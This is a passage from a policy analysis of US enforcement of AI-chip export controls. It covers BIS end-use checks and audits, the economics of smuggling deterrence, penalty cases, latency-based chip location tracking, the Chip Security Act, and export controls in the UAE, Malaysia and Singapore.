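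Until October 2022, a government could keep its companies off the Unverified List by delaying BIS's checks on them. BIS adopted a policy that month to limit such delays. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS begins to move the company onto the Unverified List, and after another 60 days BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List. Kurland (2024), a BIS enforcement official, told the Senate that the bureau added 63 parties to the Unverified List in 2023, including 31 in China for failing to schedule checks in time.

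The threat seems to have worked on China. BIS did 62 post-shipment checks in mainland China and Hong Kong in the 2022 fiscal year and 238 the next, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Some of that increase probably came from the end of China's pandemic restrictions, which had made visits difficult. The number fell to 174 in 2024, still nearly three times the 2022 figure.

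Even so, officials checked only about one in 10,000 exports to China and Hong Kong in 2024. That figure makes coverage look worse than it is, because most exports are ordinary goods that officials have little reason to check. The share of controlled shipments that BIS inspected would be a better measure, but the audit does not include it.

### Checks that nobody finished

The audits found many problems that more officers abroad would not solve. Of the 642 checks that BIS approved in China and Hong Kong between 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open in its computer system months or years later. Officers had never carried out 23 of these. They had carried out most of the other 76, but specialists had not submitted the results to a supervisor. The system could not alert managers to overdue checks, and managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors.

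The inspector general's earlier audit covered 676 checks connected with Russia and Belarus in 2022 and 2023, many of them aimed at transshipment through other countries. About a fifth ended in an unfavorable or unverified rating, so officers were finding suspicious buyers, but the follow-up was often poor. BIS is supposed to add every unverified party to an internal watch list within days, so that licensing officers look more closely at its next application. It had failed to add 15 of the 94 unverified parties, and added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. One addition took 706 days. One company that was supposed to be in Hong Kong had no premises there and had ignored a request for a check. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

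BIS accepted both recommendations in the China audit and four of the six in the Russia audit. The specialists who choose the targets search millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist searched back one year and another five. Better software and supervision would probably cost less than posting dozens more officers abroad, and would make each officer's work more useful.

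### What ten checks can find

Suppose 10 per cent of the servers sent to a country are missing, and an officer checks ten chosen at random. The chance that all ten are present is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the officer has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one missing server. Checking 29 servers would raise that to 95 per cent. If only 1 per cent were missing, ten checks would find a missing server less than 10 per cent of the time, and the officer would need about 300 checks to reach 95 per cent.

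This calculation assumes that the officer can choose any server in the country and recognise a substitute. Advance notice makes both assumptions less likely to hold. If the company uses the warning to replace half of the missing servers with convincing dummies, like those alleged in the Super Micro case, the chance that ten checks reveal a missing server falls from 65 to 40 per cent, and it falls to zero if the company replaces them all.

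The odds of finding missing servers also change when one company has taken all of them. If ten companies have 100 servers each and one has sent its entire stock to China, the share missing is still 10 per cent. An officer who checks ten servers at one company chosen at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding the diversion, while an officer who checks one server at each of the ten companies is certain to find it. Visiting more sites therefore helps more than counting more machines at each, but every extra site requires another appointment and trip. Good intelligence about which company to visit would make most of those trips unnecessary.

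BIS chooses its targets, so assuming random selection understates what well-informed officers can do, though it may overstate what badly informed ones can do, since a specialist who follows the wrong signs could keep sending officers to honest companies. The inspector general's office concluded that BIS has no real ability to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

### When smuggling pays

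Detecting one diversion deters the next only if smugglers expect to lose more than they gain. Suppose a smuggler buys a server for *c* and can sell it in China for (1 + *m*)*c*, where *m* is the premium. If the server gets through, the profit is *mc*. If officials seize it, the smuggler loses *c* and pays a penalty *F*. When the chance of seizure is *p*, the average profit is (1 − *p*)*mc* − *p*(*c* + *F*), which is positive as long as *p* is less than *mc* / ((1 + *m*)*c* + *F*).

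If a smuggler sells a server at a 50 per cent premium and would lose only the server if caught, smuggling breaks even when the chance of being caught is 0.5 / 1.5, or 33 per cent. A fine of twice the server's cost, the civil maximum for all but small sales, lowers the break-even chance to 0.5 / 3.5, or about 14 per cent. Peters (2026), the head of export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the agency's civil fines are too low to deter. He compared the limit for small sales, about $374,000, with the $1.2 million allowed for arms exports. But raising that limit would do little about AI chips, because the maximum fine for selling a single $550,000 server is already $1.1 million.

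The formula assumes that the smuggler cares only about average profit, has no other costs, and pays the full fine whenever officials seize the goods. It also leaves out prison, which many people would pay a great deal to avoid. Timing matters too, because 97 per cent of the 1,840 checks that BIS completed in 2025 took place after the goods had shipped. By the time an officer finds an empty rack in Malaysia, the smuggler may already have the buyer's money and lose only the fine. In that case, the break-even chance is *mc* / *F*.

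| Premium in China | Seizure, no fine | Seizure, fine of twice the cost | Detection after the sale, same fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 33% | 14% | 25% |
| 100 per cent | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 500 per cent | 83% | 63% | Smuggling always pays |

The last row is close to the asking prices for B300 servers in late November. At that premium, BIS would have to intercept nearly two-thirds of shipments and collect the full fine every time to make smuggling unprofitable. BIS could lower that share by basing the fine on the Chinese price instead of the American one. A $3.3 million sale would then bring a fine of up to $6.6 million, and the break-even interception rate would fall from 63 to 28 per cent.

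A shell company can also close without paying the fine. The sale is then profitable even if officials are certain to discover it, as long as they do so only after delivery.

### An arrest in Denver and two large fines

Asher Karni, an Israeli dealer living in Cape Town, sent 66 triggered spark gaps through Dubai to Pakistan in 2003. An informant had told American investigators about the order, which Karni had disguised as a purchase for a hospital in Soweto. Karni had no office in the United States, but on 1 January 2004 he flew to Denver for a skiing holiday and agents arrested him at the airport. He pleaded guilty, and in 2005 a judge sentenced him to three years in prison. Prosecutors also charged his customer, Humayun Khan, an Islamabad businessman not known to be related to A.Q. Khan, but he stayed in Pakistan, where they could not arrest him.

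American law applied to both men, but only Karni travelled to the United States. A dealer who reads about his case can avoid going there. Extradition treaties make travel to other countries risky too, although a hub's own citizens may be safe at home. Investigators also relied heavily on the informant, because the paperwork described a medical order and the switches do have medical uses.

BIS can reach a large company much more easily. In April 2023 Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, agreed to pay $300 million for selling more than 7.4 million drives to Huawei without a licence. Seagate made the drives abroad, but the foreign direct product rule covered them. The penalty was the largest BIS had ever imposed in a case of its own, and the settlement included a five-year export ban that would take effect only if Seagate broke the terms. BIS had little trouble detecting the sales, because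 Seagate had kept selling to Huawei after its two main competitors stopped.

The sales were worth about $1.1 billion, so BIS could have sought more than $2 billion. It said the fine was more than twice Seagate's estimated profit on the drives. A company that keeps its profit and pays a fine of exactly twice that amount still gains on average if the chance of a penalty is below 50 per cent. The suspended export ban was probably a bigger threat than the fine, since Seagate depends on selling its drives around the world.

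BIS was harsher with Applied Materials, a Californian company that makes equipment for chip factories. In February 2026 the company and its South Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million for 56 re-exports to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, which was on the Entity List. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) puts the goods' value at about $126 million, so the fine was twice that, the legal maximum. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that Applied Materials had sent ion implanters to South Korea for assembly and then on to China. These machines fire charged particles into silicon to change its electrical properties.

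The South Korean stop resembles a shipment through a hub, except that the intermediary belonged to the American exporter. BIS could therefore collect the fine, about two weeks of Applied Materials' profit, in California without asking a South Korean court for help. The company must also conduct two annual audits, and the senior executives and compliance staff responsible no longer work there, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*. But the shipments took place in 2021 and 2022, so SMIC had been able to use the machines for about four years by the time of the fine. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action.

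The size of the fines cannot show whether American power works best on firms with something to lose, because BIS can collect large sums only from companies that have them. In 2025 one settlement with the design software company Cadence made up $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties that BIS imposed. The bureau also reported 65 criminal convictions, but many of those it lists involve guns sent to Mexico, drugs or stolen cars, and provide little evidence about the diversion of technology.

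How companies behave before anyone fines them is better evidence. Nvidia, which had lawful business to protect, stopped selling to Megaspeed a month after Commerce asked for its records, and halted shipments to four South-East Asian countries when the November rule appeared. But Alan Hao Hsu, the Texas businessman caught in Operation Gatekeeper, kept exporting chips for about eight months, even though he was in the United States and risked prison. He may have thought he was unlikely to be arrested. If so, more frequent checks would have done more to stop him than higher fines.

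The United States can also be slow to use the powers it has. Commerce opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024 but did not put the company on the Entity List until November 2026. House Democrats have asked for records to find out whether officials mishandled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The delay may have good reasons, such as protecting evidence for a trial. But two years is a long time in this trade, and a buyer who expects to be listed has a strong incentive to order as many chips as possible first.

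### Locating a chip by signal delay

Software could check a chip's location far more often than an officer can visit. In the most promising method, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the reply. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far it can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

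Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 100 km. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 km. It could be in Johor, just across the strait, but not in Shenzhen, because a reply from there, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 750 km.

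A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to respond might be in Shenzhen, or in Johor behind a congested network or an indirect connection. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near its declared location, but cannot show that it is in China. It works well for these hubs because the main data centre sites in Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE are all more than 1,500 km from the Chinese mainland. It would be much less useful in Hanoi, where moving a chip across the border would add little delay.

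Smugglers could try to defeat the test by extracting a chip's secret key and putting it in a cheap device in Johor, which would respond in the chip's place. Relaying the messages to China and back would not work, since that would add delay. Extracting the key could be very difficult if Nvidia has protected it well, but a buyer who could make millions of dollars would have a strong reason to try. A simpler method is to disconnect the chip from the internet so that it stops responding. Chips that had not been smuggled but had broken down or were still in their boxes would also fail to respond, so someone would have to investigate to tell them apart.

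A chip's failure to respond would still be useful information. If a company in Malaysia had 1,000 chips and 950 responded from nearby, BIS could send its officer to ask about the other 50. The officer would have a list of those chips' serial numbers, instead of choosing ten machines at random. But location data would not show who was using the 950 chips, and a Chinese company could be renting all of them.

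In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that data centre operators could use to monitor their chips, and that could estimate the chips' location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Honest operators might install it to keep track of expensive equipment, but anyone diverting chips would have no reason to. The software would therefore help mainly if Nvidia or BIS made it a condition of sale, or treated a refusal to install it as a warning sign.

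### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a check of this kind for exported AI chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. Under that version, companies could use inspections of the buyer's site or written attestations instead of signal delay, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The Commerce Department would decide which methods count.

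The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' request to confirm his account. Still, the software Nvidia has already described makes it hard to believe that the basic technique is infeasible. Objections about hacking or unreliable readings are more plausible.

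The weakest option in the bill, a signed attestation, would add little to what exists now, because a diverter willing to lie to Super Micro about the end user would also lie in the attestation. The bill requires inspections to be "periodic". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that they need to be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise but is right about notice, and Commerce could address this by writing stricter rules after the bill passes.

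By November the Chip Security Act was one of at least four chip-export bills that lawmakers were pressing, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said consensus was growing in favour of limits. Supporters wanted to attach the bill to the defence authorisation act, which Congress passes almost every year. Negotiators were expected to release the final text in December. On 3 December Congress was still considering its options, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), and the bill had not become law.

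If Congress passes the committee's version this month, Commerce will have up to a year to impose the requirement. It would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country after that, so it would not affect the chips already in China. It would cover a chip already in a Malaysian data centre only if somebody sold or moved it, and a smuggler would be unlikely to report the sale.

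## Whether hub governments act, and what moves them

American officers abroad can ask to see a server but cannot seize one, so enforcement depends largely on the hub's own government. The UAE, Malaysia and Singapore all now have laws on strategic goods, meaning weapons and sensitive dual-use items. A government can pass such a law in a few months, but enforcing it requires a published list of controlled goods, an office that issues permits, officers who can recognise the goods, and ministers who will accept some lost trade.

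### Country Group C

On 26 February 2007, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) paper *Country Group C* proposed adding "Destinations of Diversion Concern" to the country groups in the American licensing rules. BIS would choose countries with heavy transshipment, weak controls and a record of failing to stop diversion, whose governments were unwilling or unable to help intercept goods. It meant to include only countries whose governments took no direct part in diversion, so the group was for hubs rather than buyers such as Iran. Exporters to a Group C country could expect to apply for licences more often, wait longer while officials checked buyers, and be refused more often.

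The notice named no country, but Washington made it clear that it had the UAE in mind, according to *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates* (Dunne 2012), a SIPRI paper by a former head of counter-proliferation policy at British customs. On 12 March, the last day of the two-week public comment period, the UAE's economy minister, Sheikha Lubna, said that her government was approving an export control law written with the US Commerce Department. Inside Trade's *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S* (2007) reported that she was "very confident" that the UAE would stay out of Group C. The UAE's president issued the law on 31 August.

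BIS never adopted the proposal. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024), in *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024*, say BIS did not need to, because the countries the proposal targeted created control systems. Dunne also says many people see the proposal as the tipping point. But the UAE had told the 1540 Committee in December 2004 that a draft law was nearly ready, and American diplomats had been pressing for the law since at least 2005. By mid-February 2007, before BIS published its notice, the UAE had set up a committee to oversee export controls, though UAE officials may have heard about Group C privately by then. The threat seems to have sped up a stalled draft law, which is a smaller effect than persuading an unwilling government to have one.

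BIS then turned to a narrower tool, licence requirements for specific foreign parties, which it had already tried on a company in Dubai. In June 2006 it had required a licence for any item subject to American export rules going to Mayrow General Trading, which it suspected of buying electronics for roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. A year later it proposed extending such requirements to any foreign party acting against American security or foreign policy interests, without imposing new ones on "entire destinations" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2007). It adopted this change to the Entity List in 2008 and put Mayrow on the list. In September 2008 American prosecutors charged eight people and eight companies, including Mayrow, over exports of electronics to Iran. BIS used the same power against Megaspeed in November 2026.

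A listing spares the honest traders in a hub, but it therefore puts little pressure on the hub's government. In 2010 Congress returned to targeting whole countries in a law on Iran sanctions. The law required the president to designate countries that allowed substantial diversion to Iran. Exporters would then need licences to send sensitive goods to those countries, and would normally be refused. The president could delay designating a country that was improving its controls. No president is known to have designated any country under the law.

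The measure most similar to Group C came in November 2026, when BIS required licences for AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries because of the risk of diversion. The UAE, Group C's original target, was not among them.

### Five years without a control list

By March 2012, Group C had produced a law in the UAE but hardly a control system. The law, passed in 2007, let officials ban or restrict exports, re-exports and transit on grounds of national security or foreign policy. Dunne found its list of offences reasonably comprehensive, but the table of strategic goods that it described as attached was missing. The government made fourteen amendments within about a year, which suggests that it had rushed the text. It did not set up the licensing committee until April 2009. In March 2012 it still had not published a control list, and the detailed regulations were still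 in draft.

UAE officials acted without the list when they wanted to. Under a Security Council resolution on Iran in June 2010, they closed 41 bank accounts, using their powers against money laundering and terrorist finance. Newspapers reported this as the closure of more than 40 companies for dealing in dual-use goods. The UAE could also cancel a trader's visa or operating licence. Officials can use these powers quickly, but doing so leaves no court record, so outsiders cannot tell how often it happens.

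In 2006 the United States asked the UAE to inspect a container bound for Iran that was thought to hold American aluminium sheet. The metal was not on any supplier regime's list, and the UAE refused, saying that it had no legal grounds to search a container in transit. When the United States asked again, Emirati officials offered to supply information so that American ships could intercept the cargo in the Gulf. They also suggested a Security Council resolution that would give every port a reason to act. The council passed one that December, and Dunne reports that the UAE went on to enforce it regularly.

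American officials saw the refusal as typical of the UAE's reluctance. Dunne interprets the episode as Washington trying to make another country enforce purely American controls. That interpretation is persuasive on the law, but the UAE's offer to help with an interception at sea suggests that it also wanted to keep the search out of its port. Iran took 17 per cent of the UAE's re-exports in 2010, so a reputation for searching Iranian cargo would have lost the UAE a lot of business.

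In 2010 Dubai's police chief said that the emirate would not enforce bilateral sanctions "under any circumstance". In practice, according to Dunne, officials detained and returned goods that had come straight from the United States in breach of its controls. If the goods had come through a third country, officials normally let them go. A diverter could therefore avoid having goods detained by routing them through a third country first.

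Dunne thinks plans for nuclear power stations did more than American pressure to improve the UAE's export control system after 2008. The UAE needed foreign suppliers, who had to be confident that dual-use goods for its reactors would not end up in a neighbour's weapons programme. In April 2008 it promised the highest standards of non-proliferation, and in October 2009 it passed a nuclear law creating a regulator that could advise on suspicious goods. This explanation fits the dates but accounts less well for the missing control list, since a government with so much to gain might have been expected to publish one within four years. Dunne attributes the delay to the scale of the planned control system, which included import licences and a single computer system linking customs in all seven emirates. *Export Control Regulations in the United Arab Emirates* repeats a harsher judgement, that the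 country had the widest gap between commitment and compliance.

Supplier countries were partly to blame. The UAE wanted European governments to tell it when exporters applied for licences to ship to UAE companies, so it could check those companies first. In late 2011, no EU member was doing this regularly. Germany now sends the UAE the end-user declarations for nuclear-related exports, according to Albright and colleagues. Such a check takes little effort, and it could have exposed some of the false end users the Khan network relied on.

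The UAE replaced the 2007 law in 2021 and issued detailed regulations in 2024, according to ATB Legal's *UAE Sanctions and Export Controls*. Its controls now apply in the free zones and cover imports and exports of everything on the main supplier regimes' lists. For goods in transit, though, only items on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists need consent, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's undated guide, *United Arab Emirates Export Control Information*. If that is still the rule, AI chips could change ships at Jebel Ali without a UAE permit.

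Trade with Russia is a harder test of hub governments' willingness to act than trade with Iran, because Russia can veto any UN embargo on itself. The UAE has not joined the Western sanctions, and the United States has blacklisted a number of companies there for supplying Russia. Albright and colleagues want supplier governments to revive the Group C threat against hubs that will not stop this trade. They consider the original threat a success, but it worked on a government that had already agreed to have an export control law, and it may have less effect on one that rejects the sanctions themselves.

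### Malaysia's summit and Malaysia's permit

Malaysia passed its export-control law six years after police traced the centrifuge parts to SCOPE's factory. In the meantime, Malaysian companies continued to serve as cover for other buyers. Between 2006 and 2009, an Iranian businessman, Majid Kakavand, had American electronics sent to his firm in Kuala Lumpur and then on to Iran. French police arrested him at the United States' request, but a French court later refused to extradite him.

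Malaysia's cabinet approved the Strategic Trade Act on 26 March 2010 and the lower house passed it on 5 April, according to the trade ministry, MITI (2010). A week later the prime minister was due in Washington for Barack Obama's Nuclear Security Summit. He probably did not want to arrive "empty-handed", as Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) put it in *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls*. The ministry said the law was needed because existing controls on goods that could help to spread weapons of mass destruction were too weak. Both explanations may be true, since the controls had been weak for years and the summit would explain the timing.

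The Act covers exports, transit, transshipment and brokering, which means arranging a sale between other parties. It closed the legal gap that the Khan network had used. At the time, Lieggi and Sabatini, in *Malaysia’s Export Control Law*, called it a positive step by a country that critics had long accused of inattention. Senior American officials later took part in a conference for the Act's tenth anniversary, which about 1,000 people watched online, according to the Department of Energy. The conference is evidence of good relations and continuing American help, but not of seizures or convictions.

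On 14 July 2025 the ministry used the Act to control AI chips. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reported that anyone who exports high-performance US-origin chips, or moves them through Malaysia, now needs a permit. The underlying provision also requires people to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know or have good reason to suspect that an item will be misused.

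The directive, updated in December as MITI (2025), lists nine product codes that are nearly identical to nine hardware codes in the American rules. For example, the American 3A090 becomes 3U090, and 4A003.z becomes 4A003.u. Malaysian officers should therefore be looking for the same chips as BIS, which they would not be if they relied on the Wassenaar list.

The legal basis for Malaysia's directive is open to challenge. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, the ministry relied on section 12 of the Act, a catch-all control limited to weapons of mass destruction. Most Chinese buyers want AI chips for commercial work, so a trader who sold to one of them without a permit could argue that nobody had reason to suspect a weapons programme, and a court might agree. The ministry could settle the matter by adding the chips to its main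 control list. It was considering this in July 2025, according to The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US-origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations*, but the December version of the directive still described them as unlisted.

No permit refusal or prosecution under the directive is publicly known. A low number of applications would not necessarily mean that officials were idle, since smugglers would not apply and honest data centres have little reason to send their chips abroad. The investigation of SpeedMatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, is the first real test of the directive, but the directive can apply only to chips that left Malaysia after 14 July 2025, more than a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

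American pressure had built up before the directive. In May 2025 a Malaysian official said that Washington was urging the country to secure its exports of sensitive technology (Export Compliance Daily, *US Urging Malaysia to Secure Sensitive Tech Exports, Malaysian Official Says*, 2025). In early July the press reported that the United States was considering limits on AI chips for Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia announced its permits about a week later (Chee, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*, 2025). A former BIS official thought the move might earn Malaysia an exemption from the coming American rules (Export Compliance Daily, *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs*, 2025).

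The Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025) recorded that the ministry issued a second directive that August, on goods usable in nuclear and missile programmes. The directive had no obvious connection to the draft chip rule, so Malaysia may have been tightening its controls more generally.

In October 2025 Malaysia went further and signed a trade agreement that bound it to mirror some American export controls. Yin (2025) warns in *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II* that the agreement could leave the country less room to make its own policy. But the government had a chip industry to protect. The industry supports 72,000 skilled workers and 7,200 local suppliers, according to Fulcrum's *Neutrality by Sector*, and Washington had threatened a 100 per cent tariff on semiconductors. In return, the United States promised to take Malaysia's cooperation into account in any tariff decision.

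Malaysia did not get the exemption from chip controls. Sixteen months after its permit rule, BIS listed it among the countries with an unacceptable risk of diversion. BIS may have concluded that Malaysia was not enforcing the rule, or the Megaspeed affair may have left it little choice. A threat gives a government a reason to act only if acting is likely to avert the penalty. Whatever BIS's reason, other hubs will have noticed that Malaysia was penalized despite its 2025 rule, whereas the UAE escaped the penalty after passing a law in 2007.

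### Singapore's own decisions

Singapore passed its Strategic Goods (Control) Act in 2002, before the Khan network's exposure and Resolution 1540. The UAE later passed its own law under pressure from Washington, but it modelled the strategic goods part on Singapore's act because it saw itself as a similar regional trading hub. A speaker explained this choice at a joint workshop with American officials, according to an embassy cable in Scoop's *Successful US–UAE Legal/Regulatory Workshop*.

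Singapore's export controls centre on weapons. *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls*, a government presentation to exporters (Feroz, 2025), describes strategic goods as items for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and the missiles that carry them, including military and dual-use goods. Servers for a commercial AI company do not easily fit that description. Singapore also does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, so it charged the traders in the chip case with fraud.

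Singapore has commercial reasons to keep its export rules narrow. About 90 per cent of the containers its port handled in 2024 were bound elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Risks to Singapore as Busiest Transshipment Hub in World* (2025). A broad duty to inspect goods in transit would affect most of the port's business.

Yet Singapore sometimes restricts exports without an order from the UN Security Council. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it banned exports to Russia of military goods and some electronics, computers and telecommunications equipment. Ministers said that a small state could not accept the invasion of a neighbour by a larger one. So Singapore objects to enforcing rules made by others, and it could write its own rule on AI chips, as Malaysia did, without abandoning that principle.

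### Scores out of 1,300

The Peddling Peril Index, published by the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, is the only comprehensive public attempt to rank national trade controls. The latest edition uses information from 2022 and 2023 to score 200 countries and territories on 104 indicators, which are grouped into five categories with different weights.

| Category | Maximum | Singapore | UAE | Malaysia | United States |
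|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International commitments | 100 | 70 | 59 | 43 | 89 |
| Legislation | 200 | 192 | 200 | 198 | 198 |
| Monitoring and detection | 200 | 166 | 166 | 145 | 157 |
| Stopping the financing of weapons programmes | 400 | 265 | 163 | 190 | 269 |
| Enforcement | 400 | 348 | 312 | 305 | 360 |
| Total | 1,300 | 1,041 | 898 | 881 | 1,075 |
| Rank | | 5th | 36th | 40th | 2nd |

All three hubs score far above the average of 579. The UAE has full marks for legislation, more than the United States, so that category evidently measures what the law covers rather than how long officials took to apply it. Much of Singapore's lead over the UAE comes from the financing category. Without it, Singapore would have 86 per cent of the available points and the UAE 82 per cent.

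The enforcement scores are more doubtful. The UAE scored 312, close to Sweden's 311 and Austria's 314, but neither of those countries has a port like Jebel Ali. Enforcement that is ample for Austria could miss a great deal in Dubai. Albright and colleagues relied on public sources, including UN and financial crime reports that contain a good deal of government self-reporting. They checked export laws directly and interviewed experts, but did not visit the countries and could not score secret matters, such as whether an intelligence service can spot a smuggling network. They also warn that a high score does not mean a country's controls are adequate.

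The index counts the ease of starting a business towards a country's ability to monitor trade, apparently as a strength. But that ease also helps diverters, so the indicator may be scored in the wrong direction.

The ranking also fits poorly with the idea that smugglers seek out the weakest hub. In the cases that prosecutors have described, AI chips went mostly through Singapore and Malaysia, which the index puts in the top fifth of the world. Smugglers could have chosen any of about 160 countries with lower scores, but those countries have few data centres or server distributors, so a large order from one of them would look odd. The index also mainly covers nuclear goods, and neither Singapore nor Malaysia had its own export rule for AI chips when the data were collected, so their high scores do not show that they controlled the chip trade.

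### Chips for Abu Dhabi

Washington has since tried offering the UAE access to AI chips in return for safeguards. In May 2025 the two governments agreed a framework on AI. The UAE promised to protect American technology from diversion and to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as the ones it built at home. That November the Commerce Department allowed Abu Dhabi's G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on security and reporting conditions that the department did not publish in full.

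The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect on 10 July, goes much further. It removes the UAE from two groups of countries of concern, one for missiles and one for chemical and biological weapons, and adds it to a group of favoured partners. Arnold & Porter's *Moving Up the Country Ladder* (2026) describes the change as recognition that the UAE is a trusted part of the American supply chain. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* is more cautious, noting that the rule widens access to exceptions but leaves the underlying licence requirements in place.

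The caution is right for AI chips, since most buyers in the UAE still need a licence. The exempt buyers are government agencies (including the armed forces), G42, its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. By then they must either become American companies, a term BIS does not define in the rule, or apply again.

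This method has some advantages over a threat. The chips go to a few large buyers at known sites, and Washington can withhold approval later if something goes wrong. G42 might then lose its supply over a scandal involving a small trader in Jebel Ali, which would give Abu Dhabi a reason to watch small traders. If G42 did become American, BIS could also fine it at home, as it fined Applied Materials.

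But the public cannot check the safeguards. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips for exempt buyers and no schedule of inspections. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) praises the UAE as a regional leader in trade controls but gives no figures for seizures, refusals or prosecutions. It says more about the UAE's help in the American campaign against Iran and the UAE's investments in the United States, which BIS values at over $1 trillion. Those may be sensible reasons to favour an ally, but they are little evidence that goods shipped to Dubai will stay there. As recently as October 2025, BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) included an entry in the UAE.

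Other hubs could draw the unhelpful lesson that investment and military help earn better treatment from the United States than adopting its export controls. Malaysia copied the American chip list into its own rules and still ended up on the list of diversion risks, while the UAE won exemptions with investment and military help that Malaysia cannot match. The difference in treatment is smaller than it looks, since BIS exempts every US-headquartered company operating in Malaysia but only eight in the UAE. However, Abu Dhabi's own AI company is exempt, and no Malaysian AI company is.

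### Why the evidence cannot settle the motive

Threats fit the timing of hub governments' actions better than the other explanations do. The UAE's law followed Group C by six months, and Malaysia's permits followed the reported draft rule by about a week. Threats may also explain why the laws came so much faster than the enforcement. A minister who wants to avert an American penalty needs something to show Washington, and a new law is easy to show. More inspections would drive business away from the port, and few people in Washington would notice them. But the UAE went nearly two years under the threat of the law that Congress passed in 2010 without publishing a control list.

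Rewards explain some actions that threats do not, such as the UAE's work on nuclear regulation after the threat of Group C had faded. Often, though, the reward is relief from a threat. Malaysia's reward for mirroring American controls was a better chance of avoiding a tariff that the United States had threatened.

Concern for its reputation is the most likely reason for Malaysia's haste before the 2010 summit. Reputation probably matters to Singapore too, because its business depends on the trust of foreign companies. But a good reputation also brings investment and keeps American suppliers willing to sell, so concern for reputation is hard to distinguish from commercial interest.

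Singapore's own interests best explain what it did about Russia, and the UAE's interests may have changed. The UAE has long had reason to fear Iran, which since 1971 has occupied three islands the UAE claims, but it also profited from trade with Iran. This year's war probably made that trade worth much less to the UAE. If UAE officials now stop more goods bound for Iran, American favours may explain little of the change.

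Three hubs and a handful of decisions are too few to separate the effect of threats from that of other motives. Ministers also have good reason to deny that they gave in to a threat, and Dunne describes decision-making in the UAE as relatively opaque. Malaysia may soon provide better evidence, because Washington has now imposed the licence requirement that Malaysia's permit rule was perhaps meant to avert. If the ministry lets the rule lapse, the threat was probably the main reason for it. If the ministry instead prosecutes a well-connected company, that would suggest it has its own motive for enforcement, unless Washington has by then offered to lift the licence requirement in return.

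## Whether centrifuge parts and AI chips pose the same enforcement problem

One lesson governments drew from the Khan network, in Resolution 1540, was that every state needs its own export controls. The chip cases also involve false end users, re-exports through some of the same ports, and officials who learned too late what had passed through. But chips differ from centrifuge parts in ways that change who is best placed to stop illegal shipments.

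### Few makers, many resellers

If the managers of SCOPE, the small Malaysian factory, had refused the order for centrifuge parts, Tahir could have looked for another workshop. Suppliers in thirteen countries made or shipped equipment for Libya's plant. No single government could have supervised them all, so realistically each state had to control its own suppliers.

Nobody can make an H200 chip in a workshop, so an agency that can get Nvidia and TSMC to refuse an order can control most of the supply. Of the differences between AI chips and centrifuge parts, this one most clearly favours centralized US enforcement.

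The advantage shrinks after the first sale. Once a small trading company in Kuala Lumpur has the server, American officials cannot search its premises, which is much the same problem they had with SCOPE's boxes. Even at the first sale, the United States needs help from Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips and local prosecutors charged nine people over Super Micro servers. The advantage would also shrink if Chinese factories could make enough good chips of their own.

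### Easy to recognise, hard to judge

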